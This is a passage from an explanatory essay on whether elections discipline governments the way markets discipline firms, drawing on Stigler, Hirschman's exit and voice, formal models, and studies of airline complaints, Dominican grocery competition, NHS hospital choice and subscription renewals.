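Firms and governments may also spend money differently to protect their gains. CORE Econ notes that rulers may pay for police to stay in power, and that firms may also spend wastefully, on advertising or lobbying for tax breaks, but may innovate too, which often benefits everybody. The formula counts only the gain, not what protecting it cost other people.

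Most importantly, the model doesn't establish how steep either curve is in practice. Someone who thinks that markets discipline firms far more tightly than elections discipline governments could accept all the algebra and still insist that duration curves are steep and demand curves flat. The algebra does show that the answer depends on how strongly customers and voters respond to bad treatment.

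### Few parties and high barriers to entry

The Chicago economist George Stigler thought the parallel was closest among small towns. In *Economic Competition and Political Competition* (1972), he imagined many cities of about 25,000 people, each offering its own mix of services and taxes. A city that overcharged would lose residents to its neighbours, so competition would force its taxes down to the cost of its services. But this takes a long time if moving is expensive, and households rarely move purely because of local services, so the pressure on most towns is probably weak.

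National elections usually offer a choice of two or three serious parties, but economists don't regard a small number of firms as proof that competition is absent. Stigler used a model that Harold Hotelling had devised for shops along a road to show that close election results don't prove that parties are competing. Voters are spread evenly along a line, from those who want no welfare spending to those who want 8 per cent of national income spent on it, and each votes for the nearer of two parties. If the parties collude, one can stand at 2 per cent and the other at 6, so that each gets half the votes and they share the benefits of office. If they compete, the first might move to 2.4 per cent and win 52.5 per cent of the vote. The second then moves inwards too, and they end up side by side at 4 per cent, each with half the votes again.

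Stigler went further and argued that even a single party with no rivals would try to learn what the middle voter wants and do it. A monopolist has no reason to sell a product people dislike when it could charge more for one they like, and a ruling party likewise creates difficulties for itself by adopting unpopular policies. On this view, competition matters mainly because it reduces what officeholders keep for themselves. The threat of a second party can have some of this effect if entry is easy. Stigler conceded that a party has to know what the middle voter wants, and that when voters' wishes keep changing, rivalry between parties is a convincing way to discover them.

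Entry is often hard, partly because incumbents write the rules. In a statement on antitrust law, the American economist James Miller compared Congress to an industry whose members meet and agree on the terms under which they will "compete", which would plainly be illegal if firms did it. Cowen, Schliesser and Trantidis add in *Democracy as a competitive discovery process* that politicians who redraw electoral districts to protect themselves resemble car dealers who lobby to keep rival showrooms out of their area. They also note that many American states actively discourage candidates from outside the two main parties.

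Firms try the same thing, as the car dealers show, but they have to persuade a legislature to help them, while legislators can often help themselves. Cowen and colleagues recommend taking the drawing of districts away from elected politicians, as the United Kingdom does, and making it easier for new parties to get on the ballot. They also favour moves towards proportional representation, which gives parties seats in line with their votes, and report that New Zealand's switch to it seems to have improved participation and the quality of government, although both were already good. However, Stigler noted the common view that the more parties there are, the less likely any of them is to carry out its programme, because coalition partners may agree on little beyond leaving things as they are.

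### One winner at a time

The most obvious difference between elections and markets is that an election usually has one winner. Stigler attributed this to the nature of the product. A country can't tax employers for social security at both 6 per cent and some other rate, but car makers can sell both large and small cars. A firm with 49 per cent of sales may be more profitable than a rival with 51, but people say a party with 49 per cent of the seats has lost.

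Stigler thought this description was misleading. He argued that a party can do very little if it wins 51 per cent of the vote once and considerably more if it wins 65 per cent twice in a row, so its influence rises gradually with its share of the vote. A minority that cares intensely about one policy can get it by trading its support on other matters. It can also win lesser offices and make a law it hates expensive to enforce. If Stigler is right, a vote almost certainly has a tiny effect, even if it has almost no chance of deciding who wins. That makes a voter look more like the phone customer, whose departure is certain to cost her company a little revenue. Stigler admitted that this didn't settle whether voting is worth the trouble.

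He tested the idea on public school spending in the 48 American states in 1954–55. Families who sent their children to Catholic and other private schools also paid for public schools, and presumably wanted to pay less. His model implied that if these families had no political influence, a one per cent fall in the share of families using public schools would reduce spending by no more than one per cent. He estimated that spending would fall by 1.09 per cent per pupil and 1.96 per cent per household. Only the larger figure is clearly above one. That figure offers some support for the view that a losing minority still influences policy, but a comparison of 48 states in a single year can't rule out that other differences between them explain the result.

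Stigler's reply works better for legislatures than for mayors. A party that loses a legislative election still has seats it can bargain with, but a mayor who wins with 51 per cent of the vote keeps the whole job. The mayor may take the narrow result as a warning but can ignore it for a full term. Accountability depends less on influence over policy than on whether officials risk losing office if they neglect voters, and that risk remains mostly all or nothing.

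Tullock, Buchanan's co-author, suggested a better commercial comparison, which Michael Wohlgemuth developed in 1999. A town has little use for two sets of water pipes, so a council may invite companies to bid for a franchise, the right to supply everyone for a fixed number of years. The companies compete hard before the contract starts, but each household then has to take its water from the winner. Parties can similarly be seen as bidding for a franchise to govern.

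The water auction makes having a single winner look less peculiar to politics, but it also shows how much a good auction requires. The water company signs a contract that states its prices and standards, and the council can sue if the company breaks it. A party that breaks its election promises usually faces no penalty until the next election. A governing party can also sometimes rewrite the rules of that election, whereas the water company cannot rewrite the rules of the next auction.

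### What each contest rewards

Some scholars accept that elections are competitive but doubt that they reward the same things as markets. *Competition and Selection in Political Economy* compares the two to diving and swimming, which are both competitions in water but select for different abilities. It accepts that one could imagine institutions under which elections and markets would select similar people, but finds it more plausible that they differ notably.

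Competition for votes differs from competition for customers in some obvious ways. A candidate for mayor has to win more votes than any opponent on a single day, and may do so by being slightly less disliked. A shopkeeper can do well with one per cent of the town's business, but has to keep costs below revenue month after month. Being good at speeches might get a candidate elected without making them any better at running rubbish collection.

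Large firms and large parties may be more alike than this suggests. Cowen and colleagues compare remarks by Steve Jobs of Apple and the former British prime minister Tony Blair, both about how to put together something that appeals to people who will never examine all its parts. When a developer criticised Jobs in 1997 for abandoning a clever piece of software, Jobs replied that a company has to start with the customer's experience and work backwards to the technology. In 2020 an interviewer asked Blair why Jeremy Corbyn, a later leader of his party, had lost when so many of his policies were popular. Blair answered that people vote on the whole package, and that policies that are popular individually can be unpopular together.

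Even if winning votes and winning customers take different qualities, elections needn't be worse than markets at punishing neglect. That depends on whether neglect lowers a candidate's chance of winning by more than charm, money or a famous name can raise it. Firms can also make up for bad service, for example with advertising. The selection argument is strongest where voters can see a candidate's charm but not the results of their work.

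### When easier challenges make politicians work less

Becker, Stigler and Wittman all treated competition as a way of protecting voters. In Camargo and Degan's model, easier competition can either strengthen or weaken a politician's reason to work, and they present their results as a reply to Stigler and Wittman.

In Camargo and Degan's model, an incumbent of unknown ability first decides how hard to work. Effort and ability both raise the chance of a success that everyone can see, so a success makes the incumbent look more able. A possible challenger, who also has a public reputation, then decides whether the chance of winning justifies the cost of running. If the challenger runs, the voter chooses between them. Camargo and Degan measure political competition by the cost of running, which works like a barrier to entry in a market.

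Lowering the cost makes the incumbent less likely to keep office after a failure, which encourages effort, but also less likely to keep it after a success, which discourages effort. The incumbent's incentive depends on the gap between these two chances, which a lower cost can widen or narrow.

| | Chance of keeping office after a success | After a failure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running is expensive | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
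| Running is cheap, and the extra challengers mostly face failed incumbents | 75% | 20% | 55 points |
| Running is cheap, and the extra challengers mostly face successful incumbents | 50% | 30% | 20 points |

Whether making it easier to run for office makes incumbents work harder depends on who is close to running. Only people with excellent reputations would consider challenging a successful incumbent, whereas someone with a middling reputation might challenge one who had failed. If most of the people close to running have middling reputations, easier entry mainly threatens incumbents who fail, so incumbents work harder. If most have excellent reputations, incumbents may work less, because even a good record no longer protects them very well.

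Voters also gain directly from having more candidates to choose from, but Camargo and Degan found that this doesn't always make up for the lost effort. Voters can be better off when running for office costs something than when it is free. This is because voters in the model can only keep or remove the incumbent. If they could adjust politicians' rewards more finely to performance, more competition would always help them. A phone company's rewards are closer to this, because its revenue changes with each customer it gains or loses.

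The result is a warning about what can happen, with no estimate of how often it does. Camargo and Degan contrast it with ordinary markets, where they assume competition benefits consumers, but they don't model a market. The earlier research they cite is mixed. One paper finds that political competition makes municipal administration more efficient, and another finds that it may increase corruption. Becker's ideal of perfectly free competition for votes may therefore be the wrong goal, even for someone who cares only about making politicians serve voters.

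### Competition as a way of finding out what people want

Cowen and colleagues defend the parallel without assuming that either kind of competition is close to perfect. They complain that supporters of markets compare real elections with ideal markets, while supporters of democracy do the reverse. In reality, both systems are full of self-interested people who don't know very much, and often only two or three large organisations compete.

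Their argument builds on the Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek's description of competition as a process of discovery. No firm knows in advance exactly what customers want. One firm guesses that customers would like a simpler product, puts it on sale and makes a profit or a loss, and other firms copy the successes and drop the failures. In politics, someone notices a grievance that the existing parties have ignored and builds a campaign around it. Polls and election results then show whether the guess was right. Both processes tend to get rid of particularly bad answers, though neither finds the best one.

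Cowen and colleagues choose digital platforms as their commercial example because these are so far from the textbook market. A platform becomes more useful as more people join it, which makes leaving harder and gives the largest firms a great advantage, much like the one large parties have in attracting donors and activists. Even so, Zoom took a significant share of video calls from Skype and Google Meet during the COVID-19 pandemic, partly because it was easier to use. Dominant firms can therefore lose ground, but the example makes markets and elections look more alike than they are, because people could try Zoom while still using Skype, whereas voters cannot try a new government while keeping the old one.

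People who hold this view also find implicit praise for democracy in the free-market tradition. Mises recommended the market by calling it a "daily repeated plebiscite", which would have been strange if votes conferred no legitimacy. But he also thought the market was the better plebiscite, so he can't have regarded the two as equally good ways of serving people.

Cowen and colleagues accept that laws, unlike most products, bind everyone, and that no policy can satisfy everyone when people's values are irreconcilable. Voters can get some variety by changing governments over time, or by voting for the left nationally and the right locally. Their main claim is that competitive systems respond to people better than uncompetitive ones do. This is a reasonable case for having elections and markets, but one could still be much faster or more accurate than the other at finding things out.

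Elections do seem to give slower and less specific feedback than markets. A supermarket can try a new yoghurt in two shops and know within weeks whether to stock it everywhere. A mayor gets one result every four years, covering schools, buses, rubbish and everything else, and can't tell from the total which of them lost votes. But a phone company can't tell from falling sales why customers left either, so it and the mayor both have to learn the reasons from complaints.

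## The view that complaint and participation matter as much as leaving

The economist Albert Hirschman observed that any organisation, however good, will sometimes let its standards slip, and asked what makes it recover. A penalty can badly damage an organisation without improving it, so he wanted to know what managers learn when people leave and whether they can still act on it. Comparing corporations and governments in this way is different from asking which loses more when it neglects people.

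### How losing customers leads to repairs

In Hirschman's 1970 book on exit and voice, markets discipline a firm when its quality slips, some customers leave, and the lost revenue prompts managers to find and fix the fault. Whether this works depends on how much revenue the firm loses. Managers ignore a small loss because sales go up and down anyway. A moderate loss alarms them while they still have the money to act. A large loss bankrupts the firm before repairs can take effect.

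Suppose a regional phone company has 100,000 customers who each pay $20 a month. It makes $200,000 a month in profit on $2 million in revenue, and has $3 million in the bank. Its network starts dropping calls, and repairs would cost $100,000 a month for a year. Its other costs stay the same however many customers leave.

| Customers who leave | Revenue lost each month | What happens |
|---|---|---|
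| 2% | $40,000 | Profit slips to $160,000, the managers blame a slow season, and calls keep dropping |
| 15% | $300,000 | The company loses $100,000 a month and spends as much again on repairs, but finishes them with $600,000 left |
| 60% | $1.2 million | The company loses $1 million a month before repairs and runs out of money in the third month |

Hirschman concluded that a firm does best with a mixture of alert and inert customers. Alert customers warn managers of a problem by leaving, and inert ones keep paying while managers deal with it. In this example, the company can take $250,000 a month from its savings for a year and give up its monthly profit of $200,000, so after paying for repairs it can bear a fall in revenue of $350,000 a month, or 17.5 per cent. It will go bankrupt before it can fix the network if more than 17.5 per cent of its customers are alert enough to leave at once,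 but it won't try to fix it if hardly any are.

More competition can therefore make recovery less likely. In CORE Econ's model, a firm with a flat demand curve sells nothing if it charges slightly too much. Such a firm has no inert customers, so it can't survive a mistake, although it has a strong incentive to avoid one.

However, what is best for the firm may not be best for its customers. The inert 85 per cent in the example pay full price all year for a service that drops calls, and their money funds the repairs. If a rival network works well, they would be better off joining it and letting the old company fail. Hirschman's argument matters more when a failing organisation is hard to replace, as is usually true of a school, a water company or a city government.

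Complaints can alert a firm to a problem without reducing its revenue. If the 2,000 customers who left in the first case had instead phoned to report where their calls were dropping, the managers would have known roughly where the fault was without losing any income. They might still have ignored the reports, since a complaint has no consequences for them unless somebody acts on it.

### When customers leave and nothing improves

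Competition can fail to improve service even when customers are quick to leave. Suppose three equally bad phone companies each lose 15,000 customers a year, half to each rival. Each also gains 15,000, so no company's revenue changes. As Hirschman pointed out, a firm like this may not even learn that its customers are unhappy. A modern phone company counts its departures and would probably know, but it would still suffer no penalty. Meanwhile, customers look for a better network that doesn't exist, when they might have been pressing their own to improve.

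Any of the three companies could take customers from the others by fixing its network, if it knows what to fix and customers can recognise the improvement. Hirschman's example of a service that meets neither condition is day care for small children, which many parents wanted before anybody knew how best to provide it. Parents who stay and explain what went wrong help the staff learn their job, while moving a child to another nursery leaves the staff at both without that information.

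Leaving can also remove the people who would have complained most effectively. Hirschman argued that when a product's quality falls, the first customers to leave may be those who cared most about it, whereas those who leave first after a price rise are usually those who cared least. Suppose twenty families do most of the complaining at a state school of 300 children. A private school opens nearby, and those families move their children there because they care about teaching and can afford the fees. The state school then loses most of its critics, even though it has lost less than a tenth of its pupils.

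The economist Milton Friedman wanted to give parents vouchers to spend at a school of their choice, so that they could express their views by moving their children instead of going through "cumbrous political channels". Hirschman replied that someone less trained in economics might naively suppose that "the direct way of expressing views is to express them". When families leave a state school, the parents who stay may have neither the time nor the confidence to complain in their place. But the families who left may have spent years complaining without result. Choice can weaken a school in this way, but the example doesn't establish how often the fear of losing pupils makes a school better.

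Hirschman first noticed the problem in Nigeria, where he studied the railways in the 1960s. Trains should have had an advantage in carrying peanuts some 800 miles from the north to the ports, but lorries were taking the trade. Competition did not push the railways to correct even their obvious inefficiencies. He argued that the managers had little to fear from losing customers because they could rely on the national treasury to cover their losses. They might have feared a public outcry, but the shippers most likely to start one had already switched to lorries.

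This is one observer's explanation of one case, and nobody can say whether a railway without competitors would have served Nigeria better. Customers with no alternative would have had more reason to protest, but managers who could ignore lost revenue might have ignored protests too.

A weak monopoly may even benefit from a little competition. Hirschman thought the telephone and the telegraph helped the US Post Office in this way. People who needed to send urgent messages and could afford to avoid the mail did so, which left the Post Office with poorer or less demanding customers. A monopolist trying to maximize profit would not have wanted to lose the customers who left, but one that mainly wanted to avoid trouble might have welcomed their departure.

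Governments are especially tempted to let their critics leave rather than respond to their complaints, because people who turn to private schools or private guards still pay their taxes. A phone company loses $20 a month in revenue when its angriest customer leaves.

### Why anybody bothers to complain

A complaint that improves a service helps everyone who uses it, including those who kept quiet. People therefore have a reason to leave complaining to others, just as Downs thought they had a reason to leave it to others to become informed. Hirschman's book treated complaint as a burden for this reason, but he later decided that this was too simple. The protests that followed the American invasion of Cambodia and the shooting of students at Kent State University in 1970 reminded him that people sometimes seek out protest for its own sake. Hirschman wrote that taking part in a movement for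 a policy can be the next best thing to having the policy.

Hirschman also observed that people's willingness to take part in public life changes far more than their preference for apples over pears. Protest can therefore be a powerful check one year and almost absent the next. It is also more likely over some failings than others. He expected customers to stop buying a food that tasted worse or a car that looked ugly, but to protest if either was unsafe.

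He found the same difference among shareholders. The traditional Wall Street rule was to sell your shares if you disliked the management. But when students and campaigners objected to companies' records on pollution and racial discrimination around 1970, American universities generally kept their shares and pressed managers to change. A report by Yale scholars recommended selling only after such pressure had failed.

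If Hirschman is right, complaint should be most useful against dangers and injustices, and least useful against the ordinary neglect in the phone company and city examples. Few people protest about dropped calls. Late buses and uncollected rubbish are closer to public causes, but they may have to get very bad before many residents give up an evening to act on them.

### Party members with nowhere else to go

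In Stigler's example of two parties competing over welfare spending, both end up proposing 4 per cent of national income, the level the middle voter prefers. Voters who want 8 per cent have no better party to switch to, so on the usual reading of such models, both parties can ignore them.

Hirschman thought this overlooked what people do when they can't leave. Party members far from the centre have the most reason to attend meetings, canvass and fight over nominations, because they can't get what they want anywhere else. He pointed out that in 1964 the Republicans had nominated Barry Goldwater, who was well to the right of most voters, for president. Hirschman took the Democrats' 1972 nomination of George McGovern, who was well to the left, as confirmation.

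Both candidates then lost by landslides. The members had changed what their parties offered, but most voters rejected it. Complaint made each party more responsive to its activists and probably less responsive to the electorate. The activists also had some means of exit, since they could stop canvassing or stay at home on election day, and a party that depends on volunteers has to take that seriously.

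### Whether complaint works without a threat to leave

Many political scientists think that complaint has force only if the person complaining could leave. In *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, Clark, Golder and Golder (2017) model this as a game between a government and a citizen. The government takes something from her, perhaps by raising a tax. She can leave, accept the loss or protest, which takes some effort. If she protests, the government either gives back what it took or ignores her. If it ignores her, she decides whether to leave or stay.

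The result follows from working backwards from the citizen's final choice to leave or stay. If she would be no better off leaving, she will stay even if the government ignores her, so it has no reason to give anything back and she has no reason to spend effort protesting. If she would be better off leaving, the government returns what it took only if her continued support is worth more to it. Complaint therefore works only when the citizen can credibly threaten to leave and the government would mind losing her.

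Clark and colleagues criticise Hirschman for assuming that firms always depend on their customers. A phone company that loses money on a customer who rings the helpline every day may be pleased when she threatens to leave.

Their example of someone who meets both conditions is Sweden's Wallenberg family, which controlled 40 per cent of the country's stock market. According to *Taking Voice Seriously* (Schoppa, 2022), they describe how even Social Democratic governments kept taxes on invested capital low because the family could have moved its money abroad. The Wallenbergs did not need to complain, since the government could foresee what would happen if it raised the tax. If this is right, counting complaints is a poor way to measure power, because the most powerful people may make very few.

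The disagreement with Hirschman is partly about definitions. Clark and colleagues count any withdrawal of support as exit, including a vote against the incumbent, which most other writers would count as voice. So when a mayor gives in to protesters who might otherwise vote for a rival, one theorist can credit the threat of exit and another can credit voice alone.

But calling a vote an exit overlooks the work of organising voters. One resident who turns against the mayor is no threat, though 10,000 may be. Clark and colleagues deliberately leave out this work by considering only groups that have already organised or don't need to.

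Gehlbach (2006), in *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, included the decision to organise and reached a subtler result. In a version scaled to 100, an organisation's leaders and members have 100 to divide if the members stay. If the members leave, they get E, the leaders get F, and the two amounts add up to less than 100. Members who have not organised receive only E, because the leaders offer just enough to keep them. Members who have organised can bargain, and the two sides split equally whatever they would lose by parting. The members then receive

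E + (100 − E − F)/2

minus the cost of organising. Suppose F is 20 and organising also costs the members 20.

| Value of leaving to the members (E) | What they receive if silent | What they receive if organised | Organised, after the cost | What they choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 | 20 | Organise |
| 30 | 30 | 55 | 35 | Organise |
| 50 | 50 | 65 | 45 | Stay silent |

A better chance to leave strengthens members who are already bargaining, but it also makes members less likely to organise. This is because each extra point of E, the value of leaving, gives silent members a full point and organised ones only half a point. When E rises from 30 to 50, the members stop organising, and the leaders give them 50 instead of 55. The members are still better off, because organising used up 20 of the 55 and left them with 35.

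Schoppa describes both models as concluding that voice has no power without exit. That fits the game by Clark and colleagues, but it overstates Gehlbach's result. In the first row, leaving is worth nothing to the members, and they still gain 20 by organising, because the leaders would also lose if the two sides parted. The members need their departure to hurt the leaders, even if it would hurt the members more.

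Gehlbach's model favours voice because it assumes that members manage to organise whenever it would benefit them. It implies that leaders always gain by making it harder to organise, but may not gain by making it harder to leave. People who can't leave will settle for less, but they have more reason to organise. This may be why some dictators, including East Germany's, have encouraged their critics to emigrate while punishing protest.

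### Between an easy exit and none

Warren accepts that the ability to leave gives people power and concludes that governments should extend that ability to everyone. At present, it belongs mainly to the rich, who can pay for alternatives to bad schools and crowded clinics. Vouchers would let poorer people do the same. He doubts that preventing people from leaving would make them speak up, because being heard in a large society takes education, time and organisation. People who lack these and can't leave are more likely to fall silent.

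Schoppa replies that a little choice can be worse than none. Losing one patient may have little effect on a hospital, particularly if another takes the bed. Most families can reach only a few hospitals or schools, so vouchers often won't create enough competition to worry providers. But vouchers may give the most determined families just enough choice to stop them organising.

His case depends on explaining why people who can't leave would organise when each could let the others do the work. He borrows an example from the political scientist Luis Medina, in which a dictator wonders whether he can safely multiply the price of water by five. People can't give up water, and nobody can find a cheaper supply on their own. The increase makes so many people desperate at once that each can expect others to join a protest, and a larger protest is safer to join and more likely to succeed. Organising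 is easier still where few people move away, because neighbours come to know one another over the years.

Protest can also work before it threatens anyone's hold on power, because a government often doesn't know how much harm it is doing. The mayor may not know that the rubbish lorries have missed a street, and may be glad to find out. The dictator could double the price and go no further once the first meetings and petitions appear. In the game by Clark and colleagues, a complaint gives the government no useful information, because the government already knows exactly what it has taken and wants to keep it.

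Schoppa combines these arguments and expects organisations to respond best when leaving is either very easy or nearly impossible. In between, leaving is too hard for the organisation to fear it but easy enough to discourage protest, so many people neither leave nor protest. A town with one failing school and one expensive alternative would be in this position.

The claim is plausible, but Schoppa presents it as a theoretical curve rather than a measured one, and asks for experiments to test it. He also assumes that complaining carries only a modest burden, but people in North Korea can be killed for speaking out. Clark and colleagues mention North Korea as a country where citizens protest little and have no credible way to leave.

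Two older studies that Hirschman reports offer some support for the idea that people complain more when they can't leave. In one of them, a 1966 survey in Columbus, Ohio, John Orbell and Toru Uno asked residents how they planned to deal with neighbourhood problems. Black residents were more likely to choose political action than white residents of similar status in similar areas, and housing segregation had left them fewer places to move to. But the survey recorded only what people intended to do, and did not test whether the city would respond.

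The other study, by J. S. MacDonald, compared provinces of rural Italy in the ten years before the First World War. Provinces with low emigration had more militant workers and more socialist voters than those with high emigration. MacDonald attributed the difference to how people owned and farmed the land, which could have affected both emigration and politics. The figures are therefore consistent with the idea that emigration reduces protest, but they don't prove it.

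### Late flights and angry tweets

Complaints to companies used to be hard to study because companies kept them private. Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman avoided this problem in *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty* (2017) by collecting every tweet that mentioned or addressed one of seven major US airlines between August 2012 and July 2014. They could identify where the passenger was or lived for many of the several million tweets, and they matched those tweets to government records of each airline's daily punctuality at each place.

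Gans and colleagues compared good and bad days for the same airline in the same place, and looked at whether a bad day increased tweets more where the airline dominated the airport. Simply comparing airports could have misled them, because an airline with few rivals might have more delays, and passengers might complain more there only because the service was worse.

Passengers tweeted more when punctuality fell, and the increase was larger where the airline ran a large share of the flights. The link was strongest for negative tweets and those that mentioned delays, so passengers seem to have been reacting to late planes. This fits Hirschman's expectation that people complain more when they have fewer alternatives.

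Gans and colleagues instead explain the pattern by what the airline stands to lose. Dominant airlines charge higher fares and so make more from each passenger. If a passenger will take ten more flights and the airline earns $50 on each, it stands to lose $500 and might offer her a $100 voucher to stay. If competition has cut its profit to $5 a flight, it stands to lose only $50 and the voucher isn't worthwhile. Passengers who expect no compensation have less reason to complain. This explanation still relies on a threat to leave, since the airline offers the voucher only because she might choose another carrier.

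The airlines' replies also fit this account. Airlines publicly answered more than 20 per cent of the tweets in one sample, and were more likely to answer people who came from places they dominated or who mentioned the frequent-flyer programme. Passengers who received an answer were also more likely to tweet at the airline again. If airlines answer according to what a passenger is worth, complaining may most help people who already matter to the company, much as the Wallenbergs mattered to Sweden.

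Telephone customers seem to behave similarly. In *Market Structure, Quality and Consumer Behavior*, Beard, Macher and Mayo studied complaints about local telephone service in the United States and found considerable support for Hirschman. Gans and colleagues report that customers in the study complained less in more competitive markets, even after allowing for their opinion of the service's quality. However, these customers complained to the federal regulator, which might order a company to act whether or not the customer could leave.

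Neither result establishes that complaints improve service. Gans and colleagues could see airlines' public replies but not their private messages, their emails or any improvements they made. A reply might lead to a refund or offer only an apology. To find out whether complaints make airlines improve, researchers would need to compare how quickly punctuality recovers after delays that draw complaints and after similar delays that don't. They would also have to separate the effect of complaints from that of lost ticket sales, since passengers who are angry enough to tweet may also switch airlines.

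## Whether customers notice poor service and leave

A phone company loses money by neglecting its customers only if enough of them notice the poor service, can get a better network and switch. The regional company in the earlier example, with 100,000 customers paying $20 a month, saves $100,000 a month by putting off repairs. If 60 per cent of its customers notice that their calls are dropping, and half of those can get a good signal from a rival, 30,000 customers could switch. If a third of them do, the company loses 10,000 customers and $200,000 in monthly revenue, twice what it saves. If only a tenth do, it loses 3,000 customers and $60,000 in monthly revenue, which is less than it saves.

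### New shops in the Dominican Republic

Poor families in the Dominican Republic receive government payments on a debit card that works only in affiliated shops, most of them small groceries. To make joining worthwhile for shopkeepers, the authorities limited how many shops could join in each district. They later discovered that some member shops had raised their prices and stocked a narrower range than shops outside the scheme. Nearly every family had another grocer within ten blocks but couldn't use the card there.

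Busso and Galiani (2019), in *The Causal Effect of Competition on Prices and Quality*, tested what happened when these families had more shops to choose from. Each of 72 districts was randomly assigned a number from zero to three, and the agency running the payments tried to add that many shops. Sixty-one shops joined in May and June 2011. The districts already had between four and five affiliated shops on average. Before the change and six months after it, the researchers asked shopkeepers what they charged for 15 foods, including rice, eggs and salami, and asked roughly 30 households in each targeted neighbourhood what they had paid.

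Prices fell by 2 to 6 per cent. The lower figures compare the 51 districts assigned at least one new shop in the draw with the 21 assigned none, regardless of where shops opened. But 13 of the 51 got no new shop, mainly because applicants failed the agency's inspection, and four of the 21 got at least one. Being assigned a shop therefore raised a district's chance of getting one by about 55 points, from 19 to 75 per cent. A 2 per cent difference between the two groups then implies a fall of nearly 4 per cent where a shop opened because of the draw. Busso and Galiani made this correction in several ways, and most of their results lie between 3 and 6 per cent. The shops had not switched to cheaper brands, so families were paying less for the same food.

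Whether quality improved depends on how it is measured. In the abstract of their 2014 draft, Busso and Galiani reported no change in the quality of goods or service. They had judged the goods by ranking brands by price, and the service partly by the range of brands and prices on offer, and found no clear change in either. But in the same draft, customers rated their last shopping trip higher where new shops had joined. In the published article, Busso and Galiani gave these ratings more weight and reported better service. The gain where a shop arrived was about 0.4 points out of 10, and the average was already close to 9. Some customers may have given higher ratings because they were pleased with the lower prices. Cleanliness and home delivery showed no clear change.

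Only 28 per cent of customers in this experiment knew the prices before they went shopping, and nearly all customers used a single shop. The arrival of a new shop made customers only 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to switch to a newcomer, but the older shops still cut their prices by 5 or 6 per cent. A minority who switch can therefore protect the customers who stay, as long as the shopkeeper doesn't keep charging those customers the old price. Food is also an easy test, because a family buys rice every week and can judge its quality when they eat it.

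### Hospitals with fixed prices

Patients rarely choose a hospital and may not be able to judge the treatment they get. In 2006, England's National Health Service (NHS), which treats patients free of charge, began giving people who needed planned treatment a choice of at least four hospitals. The government paid hospitals a fixed price for each type of treatment, so they could not attract patients by being cheaper.

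The American Economic Association's *When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (2016) describes a study of hospital competition by Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Carol Propper. Heart-attack patients' 30-day survival rate was 2.3 percentage points higher at the hospitals facing the most competition from nearby rivals than at those facing the least. The hospitals achieved this with no detectable increase in spending. Patients had also begun to move towards hospitals with shorter waits and better survival records. But people with only one hospital nearby mostly missed these gains.

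Researchers studying the effects of patient choice on hospitals often look at heart-attack patients, because they go wherever the ambulance takes them. If sicker patients chose the better hospitals, those hospitals would look worse than they were. The method assumes that a hospital that is good at emergencies is also good at planned operations, for which patients can choose their hospital.

Moscelli, Gravelle and Siciliani (2020), in *Hospital competition and quality for non-emergency patients in the English NHS*, studied a reform that gave patients more choice of hospital. They measured the share of patients who returned to hospital as emergencies within 28 days of a planned operation. Compared with hospitals that had no rivals, the reform raised this share at hospitals with an average number of rivals by 0.57 percentage points after hip replacements and 0.30 points after knee replacements.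 The averages before the reform were 5.72 per cent and 1.9 per cent. The study found no effect for heart bypass patients.

Moscelli and colleagues think the fixed price explains this. If the government pays £6,000 for a hip replacement that costs the hospital £6,500, a hospital that attracts a hundred more patients by improving its care loses £50,000. Patients' freedom to go elsewhere puts no pressure on a hospital that loses money by treating them. The researchers' rough calculations suggest that hospitals were losing more on hip and knee replacements than on heart bypasses. The reform also reduced deaths among emergency patients with heart attacks and broken hips, so hospitals may have moved effort from planned operations to emergency care.

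An earlier NHS reform had worse results. Propper, Burgess and Gossage's *Competition and quality* covers 1991 to 1999, when hospitals competed mainly on price and little information about quality was available. Where competition was stronger, waiting times fell but more heart-attack patients died. Waiting times were easy to see, but a hospital could save money on care without buyers noticing. Similarly, a driver whose garage needlessly replaces a working part gets back a car that runs well, and may recommend the garage to friends.

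### Subscriptions that nobody cancels

Mises described the market as a daily vote, but many customers now keep paying a company by doing nothing. *Explaining negative option billing* (Rijo, 2026) uses the term for any arrangement in which a seller treats a customer's silence as agreement to pay. The most familiar kind is a subscription that renews every month until somebody cancels it.

Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, use the replacement of payment cards to estimate how many subscribers would leave if they had to decide. When a bank replaces an expired or missing card, the new one has a different expiry date and security code, and sometimes a different number, so the seller usually can't take the next payment until the subscriber enters the new details. A subscriber who does nothing then loses the subscription instead of renewing it. A card's expiry date has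 nothing to do with how good a streaming service is that month, so a sudden jump in cancellations when cards are replaced suggests that people had been paying for something they no longer wanted.

Einav and colleagues used US card records from 2017 to 2021 to check whether more subscribers left when their payment cards were replaced. They studied ten large services, including entertainment, home security and newspapers. About 2 per cent of a service's original group of subscribers left in an ordinary month, compared with about 8 per cent a month around the time of a card replacement. Subscribers do not seem to have abandoned the replacement card and moved their subscriptions to another one, because spending on groceries and petrol returned almost exactly to its old level on the replacement.

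The records can't show whether these subscribers had forgotten about the subscription or found it too much trouble to cancel, so Einav and colleagues modelled each possibility separately. In the first model, subscribers think about the subscription only in some months. The estimated chance that they do so in any given month averaged 18 per cent, and ranged from under 5 per cent at one service to 50 per cent at another.

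Suppose that a service suddenly became so bad that none of its subscribers wanted it any more, and that they noticed at these rates.

| Chance of thinking about the subscription each month | Still paying after 1 month | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5% (lowest of the ten services) | 96% | 76% | 58% |
| 18% (average) | 82% | 30% | 9% |
| 50% (highest) | 50% | 2% | Less than 1% |

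The estimates come from subscribers who gradually lost interest, which is closer to what happens when a service slowly gets worse. People would probably notice a sudden collapse faster.

Inattention raised sellers' revenue by an estimated 87 per cent on average, compared with what they would have earned if subscribers had made a fresh decision every month. The increase ranged from 14 to 230 per cent. At the service with the largest increase, affected subscribers stayed for an average of 14.2 months instead of 3.9. The second model, in which people know what they are paying for but dislike the trouble of cancelling, gave an average increase of 120 per cent.

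These figures are calculated as if the same people would sign up at the same price whatever the renewal rules. But some customers expect to forget to cancel. Einav and colleagues cite an experiment with a European newspaper in which fewer people accepted a subscription that renewed automatically than one that ended by itself. Sellers therefore lose some customers at the start, which offsets part of what they later gain from the others.

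Hirschman valued inert customers, who stay when service gets worse, because their money keeps a firm going while it fixes the problem. But if nearly all its customers are inert, the firm has little reason to fix it.

### Texas households and their electricity

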